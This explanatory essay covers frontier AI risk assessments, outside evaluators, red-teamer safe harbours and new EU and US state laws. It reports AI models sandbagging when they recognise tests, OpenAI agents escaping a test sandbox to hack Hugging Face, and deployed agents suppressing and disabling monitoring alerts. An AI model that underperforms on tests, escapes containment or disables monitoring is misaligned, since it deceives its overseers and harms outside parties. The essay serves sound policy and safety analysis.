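# Risk Assessments, Outside Evaluators and Legal Protection for Red-Teamers in Frontier AI

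## What risk assessments, outside evaluations and safe harbours are

A risk assessment is a frontier developer's documented judgement of what severe harm one of its models could cause and whether its safeguards against that harm suffice. Frontier developers are the few firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They do most of the work on these assessments themselves, often on models that nobody outside the company has seen, though some jurisdictions now require parts of it by law. An outside or third-party evaluation is a test of a model or its safeguards by an organisation other than the developer. A safe harbour is a promise to protect people from legal or other penalties if they keep to stated conditions. In frontier AI, the people who want one are mostly researchers who probe models for flaws.

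People disagree mainly about who should check the developer's judgement. Some would leave the assessment with the company and have it publish the results. Others want legally required verification by independent bodies, evaluators working inside the company, or legal protection for anyone who tests in good faith.

### One assessment, step by step

Help with cyberattacks is a useful example of a threat because OpenAI published its rules for it in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and publicly applied them to a model called Astra in 2026. Other developers' policies differ in detail but are largely similar in outline. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared the policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found recurring commitments on how thoroughly to test, when to test and when to halt development.

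The assessors begin with a threat model, a scenario that describes who could do what with the AI model and how bad the harm would be. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it involves thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In its cyber scenario, roughly, a capable model removes the bottlenecks that attackers face today, and the resulting volume of attacks upsets the balance between offence and defence. The outcome also has to be new, meaning that nobody could bring it about at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021.

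The next element is a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the scenario becomes realistic. OpenAI has two, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High if it can automate a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a stated goal. Because these thresholds are described in words, someone has to decide when a test result meets them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, objects that the High threshold is vague and that a model might make human hackers far more productive well before it "automates" anything.

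The company then tests the model. A common format is the capture-the-flag exercise, where the solver must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI sets in advance the score it will treat as a sign that a model may have crossed the threshold. If automated tests leave doubt, it can add slower work, such as expert probing or trials by outside evaluators. Elicitation is the effort to draw out everything a model can do. OpenAI aims to match what a determined attacker could extract, so it uses the most capable settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses.

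Staff write up the results for the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders that weighs the quality of the tests as well as the scores. Its conclusion can be tentative. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. On 1 September, after further tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level.

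The company also tests its safeguards, since they may keep people from using a model's dangerous abilities. Safeguards against malicious users include training the model to refuse, monitoring for misuse, and reserving the strongest tools for trusted customers. For a model that causes harm of its own accord, they include overseeing its actions and limiting what it can reach. National CIO Review's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches 'Critical' Cybersecurity Level* reports that in jailbreak tests, which use prompts meant to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one prohibited request in twelve for the other safeguards to catch.

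Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. OpenAI staff set out how harm could still occur, what protects against each possibility, the evidence that the protection works and the limits of that evidence. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI attaches no number to that phrase, and according to the outside commentary, it is very unclear what level of assurance would be enough. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI allows itself to lower its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the other developer.

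In the last step, the group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. These decisions cover internal use as well as public release, because a model that is good at hacking can do damage while the company uses it internally, whether or not it is ever released. At the High cyber level, OpenAI requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, and at Critical it requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before each move to the next. With Astra, OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet its stricter controls, then released the model on 3 September and limited access to its strongest cyber tools. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also hinder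 some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Outsiders take part in this process largely at the company's discretion. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI brings in third-party testers if it judges that a model warrants them and such testing is available. For Astra, it said that it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations. The framework also called for a halt to development at the Critical level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. Eleven days after the first Astra announcement, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. The revision need not be suspicious, because OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to make one before any model reached the Critical level. Still, OpenAI set the threshold,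 ran the tests, judged the results and could change the rules.

### How a test can miss a dangerous ability

Suppose a developer decides that solving 30 out of 50 tasks will be the sign that a model has crossed its cyber threshold. Its testers give the model a plain command line and one attempt at each task. The model solves 21, the testers report that it is below the threshold, and the developer prepares to release it with no special protection against hacking.

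A second team improves the set-up for the same model. It uses a version that does not refuse, and gains six tasks that the model had declined rather than failed. It also adds software that lets the model keep notes and retry after an error, and gains seven more, which brings the score to 34.

The first result was a false negative, which *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines as a case where a dangerous capability exists but remains undetected. An attacker who spends weeks building tools around the released model may get the second team's results, and will meet none of the safeguards that a correct score would have triggered. Low scores deserve more suspicion than high ones because a failure may only mean that the tester did not find the right method, whereas a model that solves a task has shown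 that it can, unless it had already seen the answer. OpenAI accordingly treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Testers can also overestimate a model, and Charnock and colleagues expect that more time and information would reduce both kinds of error.

Even with strong tools, a model may recognise a test and do worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework allows two responses: find an elicitation method that overcomes the underperformance, or assume a cautiously high estimate of the model's real ability. It is unclear how long the first will keep working. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warns that models are becoming so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to test how models act when they believe nobody is watching.

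An outside evaluator might have caught the error in the invented case. Outsiders bring their own methods, so they may find the better set-up, and they have no product to launch. But an evaluator who had only a few days to test the release version, with its refusals intact, would probably also have scored it near 21. The company would then have two false negatives that seemed to confirm each other. Charnock and colleagues observe that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests, build custom software or rerun failed tests.

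### Evaluation, verification, audit and red-teaming

People use these words loosely, so a company that says outsiders "tested" a model may mean any of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the first three separately. An evaluation measures or analyses some property of a model or of the organisation that runs it. Both teams in the invented example carried one out. Verification confirms whether a particular claim is true, such as the claim that the testers used a version without refusals. In an audit, which is broader, a qualified party systematically examines a company's activities, records and technology to establish whether its claims are accurate or whether it meets a stated standard. An auditor of the invented company could find, without running any hacking tasks, that the testers had ignored the company's own rule on elicitation.

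Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave, for instance by getting the released model to write working attack code. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes it from the work of subject experts, who try the model on realistic tasks and rate how useful its help would be to a novice. Red-teamers can show that a safeguard breaks, but their report may not cover whether the company's capability score was right.

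### Four kinds of access

The access that the company gives any of these people limits what they can find. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into four kinds. In the table, "weights" are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its behaviour, and "activations" are the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. The examples continue the invented case.

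| Access | What the evaluator has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's inputs and outputs only | The evaluator asks the model to break into a practice server and reads the reply. |
| Grey-box | Black-box access plus some internal information, such as output probabilities or raw reasoning text | The reasoning text shows that the model found the flaw and then declined to use it. |
| White-box | Full access to weights, architecture and activations | The evaluator retrains the model so that it stops refusing, and runs the tasks again. |
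| Outside-the-box | Material around the model, such as training data, source code, internal test results, logs and staff | The company's logs show that in seven failed tasks the model hit an error and had no second attempt. |

A company can grant outside-the-box access alone or with any of the other types. The boundaries between those other types are not firm. Brundage and colleagues classify access to raw reasoning text as grey-box, as the table does, while Charnock and colleagues classify it as black-box. White-box testing does not require the company to hand over a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" for access that lets evaluators run any analysis they like through an interface but not copy the weights.

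### Two meanings of "safe harbour"

Suppose a researcher tests a public chatbot without the company's invitation and gets it to produce working attack code so that she can report the weakness. She may well have broken the company's terms of service. A legal safe harbour is a promise or rule that nobody will sue or prosecute her for the test if she acted in good faith and followed set conditions. A technical safe harbour is a promise that the company will not suspend or limit her account for it.

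"Safe harbour" can also mean protection for the developer. Suppose an attacker uses a company's model to disable a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the company. A law might protect the company because it had already passed an outside check. "Developer liability shield" is a clearer name for this protection. Brundage and colleagues use "safe harbour" in both senses in one paper. They recommend protection for good-faith safety research and auditing, but their glossary entry describes reduced penalties or immunity for organisations that find their own violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. The two kinds of protection benefit different people, so a person can favour either one and oppose the other. From here on, "safe harbour" alone means the protection for researchers.

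### Voluntary testing by outsiders, 2023 to 2025

Outside testing of frontier models developed through agreements between developers and a small number of organisations. METR's list of model evaluation reports begins in March 2023 with GPT-4 and Claude. It has three entries for 2024 and nine for 2025, three of which cover Chinese models that METR tested without the developers' involvement. Governments encouraged outside testing through voluntary commitments at the AI summits in Bletchley and Seoul, and OpenAI (2025) published a progress report on those commitments. Casper and colleagues found that, as of January 2024, developers still did most evaluations of unreleased or proprietary models in-house, and the outsiders they invited were mostly limited to querying the model. Red-teaming also expanded. OpenAI reported in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more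 than 100 external red-teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them, worked on GPT-4o before its launch. For GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI gave outside teams early versions of the model, let those working on cyber and biological risks test it with and without safety measures, and showed several organisations its raw reasoning. Private contracts still set the terms of this work. The excerpts that OpenAI published from its agreements that November required evaluators to submit their work for the company's written approval before publishing it.

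## What laws now require of frontier developers

Four laws now add duties to the contracts and voluntary commitments under which outsiders test frontier models. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's SB 53 since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 phases in its main duties from 2027 to 2028. All four require the largest developers to address severe risks, document how they do so, and give a public authority some information about the result. They differ most on whether anyone outside the company must check this work. No US federal law imposes comparable duties, though some federal bills propose audits of frontier companies (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*).

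### The European Union

The heaviest EU duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The European Commission, which enforces these rules through its AI Office, describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or from others with an equivalent impact. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can designate others. The American state laws start at 10^26 operations.

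Article 55 of the Act requires providers of these models to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks that could arise from their development, sale or use. Providers must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The article does not require an outside evaluator. One of the Act's recitals, which guide interpretation but are not themselves binding, treats internal and independent external testing as alternatives.

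Most of the detail is in the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in 2025. According to the European Commission, its Safety and Security chapter concerns only the small number of companies subject to Article 55 of the AI Act. Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Meta, which declined to sign in July 2025, has to show compliance some other way, as does any other company that doesn't sign.

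The chapter describes a process much like OpenAI's. The main difference is that the company must send its reasoning to the AI Office in a "Model Report" by the time it places the model on the market. Signatories publish summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The chapter requires a signatory to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to running its own tests, with two exceptions. A signatory can skip external evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already gone through an adequate assessment. It can also proceed without external evaluators if it searched early and in good faith, for instance through a public call, and found no one qualified, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

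The exception for similarly safe models is probably the more important of the two, because whether it applies depends partly on the developer's own tests. If those tests missed a danger, the company might conclude that the new model was no more dangerous than the old one and did not need outside evaluation. The AI Office would receive the company's justification and could challenge it, but only after the company had decided.

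After release, signatories must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to its reasoning text, and to a version with the fewest safeguards. The same exception for similarly safe models applies. The Code also restricts companies from retaliating against these evaluators.

The Commission has been able to issue fines under these rules since 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. Article 91 lets it request documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model through an interface or to the source code. Article 93 lets it require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover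 or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

These powers go beyond those in the state laws, none of which lets a regulator send in its own evaluators. Outsiders may find it hard to follow how the Commission uses its powers. The Act does not require the Commission to publish its requests for information, so the public may learn of one only if the Commission or the company discloses it.

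### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on a "large frontier developer", which is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

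This is a much lower bar than OpenAI's own threshold for severe harm, but the definition is narrower in one respect. It covers a cyberattack only if no human meaningfully supervises it, so it seems to leave out attacks in which a hacker directs the model throughout. Addressing such attacks is a large part of the purpose of developers' cyber thresholds.

A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten matters, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of third parties and the risks of internal use. The statute does not set the thresholds or a quality standard for the tests. It also does not require the company to use third parties, and a framework that promised outside evaluation whenever management thought it useful would probably satisfy the wording. The company must follow its own framework, and each violation can bring a civil penalty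 of up to $1 million. It may still rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Before or when it releases a new model, a large developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. Giving a model to an outside party mainly for evaluation does not count as release. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

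The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. It protects staff who work on critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general or a federal authority. Since no outsider has to check the assessments, these employees may be the most likely to reveal that a summary was misleading.

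### New York and Illinois

New York repealed the first version of its RAISE Act and replaced it with one close to California's law. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* defines frontier model, large developer and catastrophic risk in nearly the same words as California's law. Some of its terms are stricter. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles the ten matters, and it can depart from quarterly internal-use summaries only if the state agrees. It must also file a statement of ownership and contacts, and pay a share of the cost of supervision. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each.

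The larger difference may turn out to be the new office that New York is setting up in its Department of Financial Services. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the office will have power to make rules. It might therefore ask for more informative summaries without new legislation, though it is not yet known how far it will use that power.

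Illinois adopted the same basic duties in July 2026 and added an audit requirement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law, SB 315, as the first American law to mandate third-party audits of large AI developers. Each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later.

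The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* restricts who may audit a frontier developer. The auditor must have demonstrated competence and experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result.

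The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever the company published under the Act. This is outside-the-box access, in the terms used earlier. The Act does not mention access to the model itself, so an auditor who wanted to run tests would have to argue that the tests were necessary. The company may insist that the auditor read documents on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking.

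The auditor judges whether the company has substantially complied with the section on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements. The auditor's report must describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The auditor does not have to decide whether the risk is acceptable. In the earlier example, the company's weak cyber test would have complied if the company's own rule had called for one attempt with a plain command line.

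Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also receives a redacted copy, although the Act's public-records provisions account for the possibility that officials may hold the full version. A company that fails to arrange the audit faces the same fines as in New York, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

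Illinois's frontier AI law requires an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the employee who made the report. California's SB 53 already requires one in almost the same words, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the Illinois channel as an advance on California. The Illinois law does go further than New York's, which has no whistleblower provisions.

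### Audit duties that lawmakers dropped

Illinois is an exception partly because other legislatures removed similar clauses. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's final act dropped a third-party audit duty found in earlier drafts and lowered the fines. A summer 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but the enacted text does not. California's legislature passed a bill that included annual audits, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

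Two other California bills from 2025 deal with outside evaluators. SB 813, as first drafted, would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers a defence in some injury lawsuits, an early example of a developer liability shield. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence and a way for the public to report misconduct. Neither bill, in those versions, would have required frontier developers to undergo an audit. They address a problem that Illinois will face in 2028, because its law requires competent auditors but doesn't create a body to license them.

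The table compares the four laws. The EU column combines the Act with the Code, which binds only companies that sign it.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California |
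| What must be assessed | Systemic risks at EU level | Catastrophic risk, by the company's own framework | As in California | As in California |
| Does internal use count? | Sometimes; research before market placement does not | Yes, through confidential summaries to the state | Yes, likewise | Yes, likewise |
| Must an outsider check? | Not under Article 55; by default under the Code, with exceptions | No | No | Yes, every year from 2028, for compliance |
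| What access does the outsider get? | After release: the strongest version, its reasoning text and a version with the fewest safeguards | None specified | None specified | All materials reasonably necessary, under security limits |
| What is published? | Summaries, where necessary for safety | Framework; transparency report at release | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report |
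| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

### One company under four laws

Suppose a company called Larch earned $600 million last year. In early 2028 it finishes training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and decides not to release it. Engineers in California, New York, Illinois and Dublin use the model every day to write code.

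In California, Larch is a large frontier developer because it exceeds both the computing and the revenue thresholds. It must publish a framework that covers internal use and send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments. It does not have to publish a transparency report, because it has not deployed the model. The public could read Larch's general promises without learning that the model exists. If Larch had earned only $400 million, it would not have to publish the framework or send the summaries, but it would still have to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

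New York's law would make little more information public. Larch would file its ownership statement, pay its share of the costs, and send similar confidential summaries to the new office every three months, unless it persuaded the office to accept them less often.

The Illinois audit applies even though Larch has released nothing, because the duty depends on the company's size and on what it has trained. An auditor could ask for the full internal-use assessment, compare it with the summary sent to the state, and check whether Larch followed its framework. Nothing else in the three state laws entitles an outsider to see the evidence behind a claim about an unreleased model. But the auditor would come only once a year, and by then Larch might have used the model for many months.

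Larch's legal position in Europe depends on what the Dublin engineers are doing. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Larch might claim that exclusion if the engineers are only experimenting on the model.

If Larch put its model into daily use as a coding assistant, it would probably owe the full set of EU duties, including external evaluation if it had signed the Code and no exception applied. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) treats a model as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Purely internal processes are exempt only if the company meets every condition, including that the model does not carry systemic risk. Larch's model is presumed to carry that risk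 because its training compute exceeded 10^25 floating-point operations. The maximum fine for a company of Larch's size would be about $18 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

"Putting into service" covers a company's own use within the EU, so Larch could probably avoid these rules by not using the model in its Dublin office. Avoiding SB 53 would be harder while Larch trained and used the model in California.

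### The Hugging Face breach and the duty to report

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a supposedly isolated testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Goyal and colleagues claim that SB 53 did not require the breach to be reported. They say the law covers only narrowly defined incidents involving death, bodily injury, or catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

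SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The California Legislature defined four kinds, and most of them support the claim:

- **Theft or alteration of a frontier model's weights** counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, and no account of the breach describes either.
- **Loss of control of a model** has the same condition. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but nobody is reported hurt.
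- **Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about** fits the conduct, since the agents carried out a cyberattack without human direction. On the natural reading it also needs more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, which nobody has alleged.
- **Deception of the developer** needs no injury at all. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

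SB 53's exemption for deception is narrower than the claim suggests. The law exempts a model's deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls only in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". A test of hacking skill is designed to elicit attacks on practice targets, so if the agents deceived OpenAI's monitoring on their way out of such a test, the exemption would probably not apply.

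Breaking out of a sandbox through a software flaw subverts a control, but it may not be deceptive. It is also unclear how much evidence would show a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, though an autonomous attack on an outside company seems at least relevant. OpenAI may have had no duty to report, but the law's text does not settle this, and neither does the fact that the breach began in a test. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed a report, because the law exempts these reports from public records requests and the Office of Emergency Services publishes only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027.

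A later disclosure may fit the deception clause better. The Associated Press reports that in early October OpenAI said it had found that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Because the agents were in use, OpenAI would have a harder time invoking the exemption for evaluations. Whether the law required a report would depend on what the agents did and how much danger their actions revealed.

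The newer state laws would not close this gap. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois and New York give developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. But both states copied California's four kinds of incident, so a developer with nothing to report in California would have nothing to report there either. The EU Code is worded more broadly. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, whether or not anyone is injured. Whether the Code applies to this breach would depend on whether the models involved count as being on the EU market. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the models included GPT-5.6 and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

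### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach. He alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. His office argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

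Bonta relies on older and more general law. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and one for public nuisance. Neither claim seeks the penalties in SB 53. This may be partly because SB 53 provides for fines, while Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests and monitors its models and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. SB 53 leaves him free to sue under other laws, since its duties add to theirs.

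He also seeks fines of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. The complaint cites more than 80 occasions, reported by OpenAI itself, on which the company lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted each occasion as one violation, the fines would total about $200,000 per defendant. A court could count violations differently, for instance by treating each misleading statement as one, but the court order he seeks would probably still matter more to OpenAI than the fines.

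OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the breach. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. If the case goes forward, the state may be able to demand internal documents and testimony about how OpenAI ran its tests, which is more than it would get from the summaries SB 53 requires.

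## The case for self-assessment with public disclosure

Illinois is so far the only one of these jurisdictions to require a yearly outside audit, and some people believe the others were right not to. They think developers should assess their own models, publish the results and invite outside reviewers when the developers find it useful. California's SB 53 comes close to this, because it requires companies to publish but doesn't require anyone to check what they publish.

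The Trump administration is the most powerful supporter of this view. President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that AI companies "understand that they have to self-police", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. Companies support it to varying degrees. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that voluntary controls and audits should give people more confidence in the technology, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the same commitments only "a start". National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* finds a legitimate argument for letting companies decide how to control their models, but says government should set minimum requirements.

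### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. The one-page text starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

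Each company commits to four layers of control. It monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator also checks this. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to develop common standards, and accepted that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

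Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty, sets no penalty and puts no agency in charge. According to National Law Review, it also leaves open who may serve as an auditor, what independence means, how auditors should test, what they must report and whether anyone will publish the results. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a developer whose auditor also helped design its controls. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in stricter standards for auditors, but the accord does not clearly rule out this arrangement.

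The accord also sets a modest goal for the auditor, which is to determine whether the controls "are operating as intended". The company decides what it intends, so a weak test could pass if staff carried it out as planned.

The administration met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for their controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may be hired before the standards they are supposed to check exist. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee meet by that date.

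### Developers know their systems best

To judge how dangerous a model is, an assessor needs to know how the developer trained it, what tools bring out its abilities and how its safeguards fail. For the most part, only the developer's staff know these things. Their judgement is therefore likely to be the most accurate available, and a regulator who overrode it would usually substitute a less accurate one.

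National Law Review accepts that developers have technical knowledge that regulators and outsiders may lack. Outside evaluators who get only a few weeks with a model have little chance to acquire that knowledge.

But a company can know about a danger and still not act on it, because delaying a launch costs money. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the accord, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is accurate, the people who knew the systems best warned of the danger and were overruled. Executives might have ignored an outsider too, but a report that a regulator or the public could also read would be harder to ignore.

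Outsiders also know less partly because the developer decides how much access they get. The argument is a good reason for developers to do most of the testing, but a much weaker one for letting nobody else look at the results.

### The science of evaluation is young

A law that requires a test has to settle what counts as a good test. Nobody yet has a reliable way to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and existing methods can go out of date within months. A law would therefore risk locking in a poor test. Companies would work to pass it, and the public would trust a pass more than it deserved. On this argument, it is better to let companies keep improving their methods and publish what they did.

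Probably the best argument for self-assessment is that a test fixed in law could quickly go out of date. OpenAI's models improved so quickly at hacking exercises in late 2025 that a test that separated weaker models from stronger ones in the summer might have been nearly useless by winter. Models that recognise when they are being tested make the problem worse, because they may not try their best, and a legal pass mark is only meaningful if they do.

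The main reply is that a legislature can require an outside check without prescribing a test. Illinois does this with its compliance audit, and the EU's "state-of-the-art" standard can change as the field does. National Law Review expects a duty to have effective controls and independent testing to stay useful much longer than detailed technical rules.

Immature testing methods are also a problem for self-assessment. If no test can reliably show that a model is safe, the developer's own test can't either, and there is more reason to have a second team try different methods.

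Flexible rules avoid fixing a bad test in law, but they also give the auditor less to enforce. Until researchers agree on what a thorough test looks like, a mandatory audit may mostly confirm that a company did what it promised. That would be useful for catching broken promises, but many people would expect more from an audit.

### Few people are qualified to audit

An auditor of a frontier developer needs two kinds of expertise. Desai explains that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine a company's controls and evidence. If the law required audits before enough people had both, companies would have to wait for good auditors or settle for bad ones, and a bad audit could falsely reassure people.

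The federal government has little spare capacity to test AI models. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press report, says the Commerce Department's testing centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The centre has lost staff and has no permanent director.

Such shortages usually ease once the service is required. Few firms will train auditors for work that nobody has to commission, and Illinois has given them until 2028 to prepare. Early demand should also be low, because only a handful of companies are large enough for the law to cover. Desai points to a recent joint offering from AICPA, the American accountants' association, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. The offering combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests. This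 is encouraging, but testing commercial agents is very different from judging whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon.

The accord weakens the objection that there are too few competent auditors for a mandate. Its six signatories have promised to hire external auditors a year before Illinois's duty begins, so they either expect to find competent ones by then or are willing to proceed without them.

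### Disclosure lets others judge

Supporters of disclosure argue that publishing an assessment gives a company a reason beyond goodwill to assess its models honestly. Customers who find the assessment unconvincing can buy from someone else, investors can sell their shares, and courts can punish false claims. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, made the commercial argument at the signing of the accord when he said, "Safety is how trust is earned." Given these pressures, supporters conclude, the state does not need to appoint a checker.

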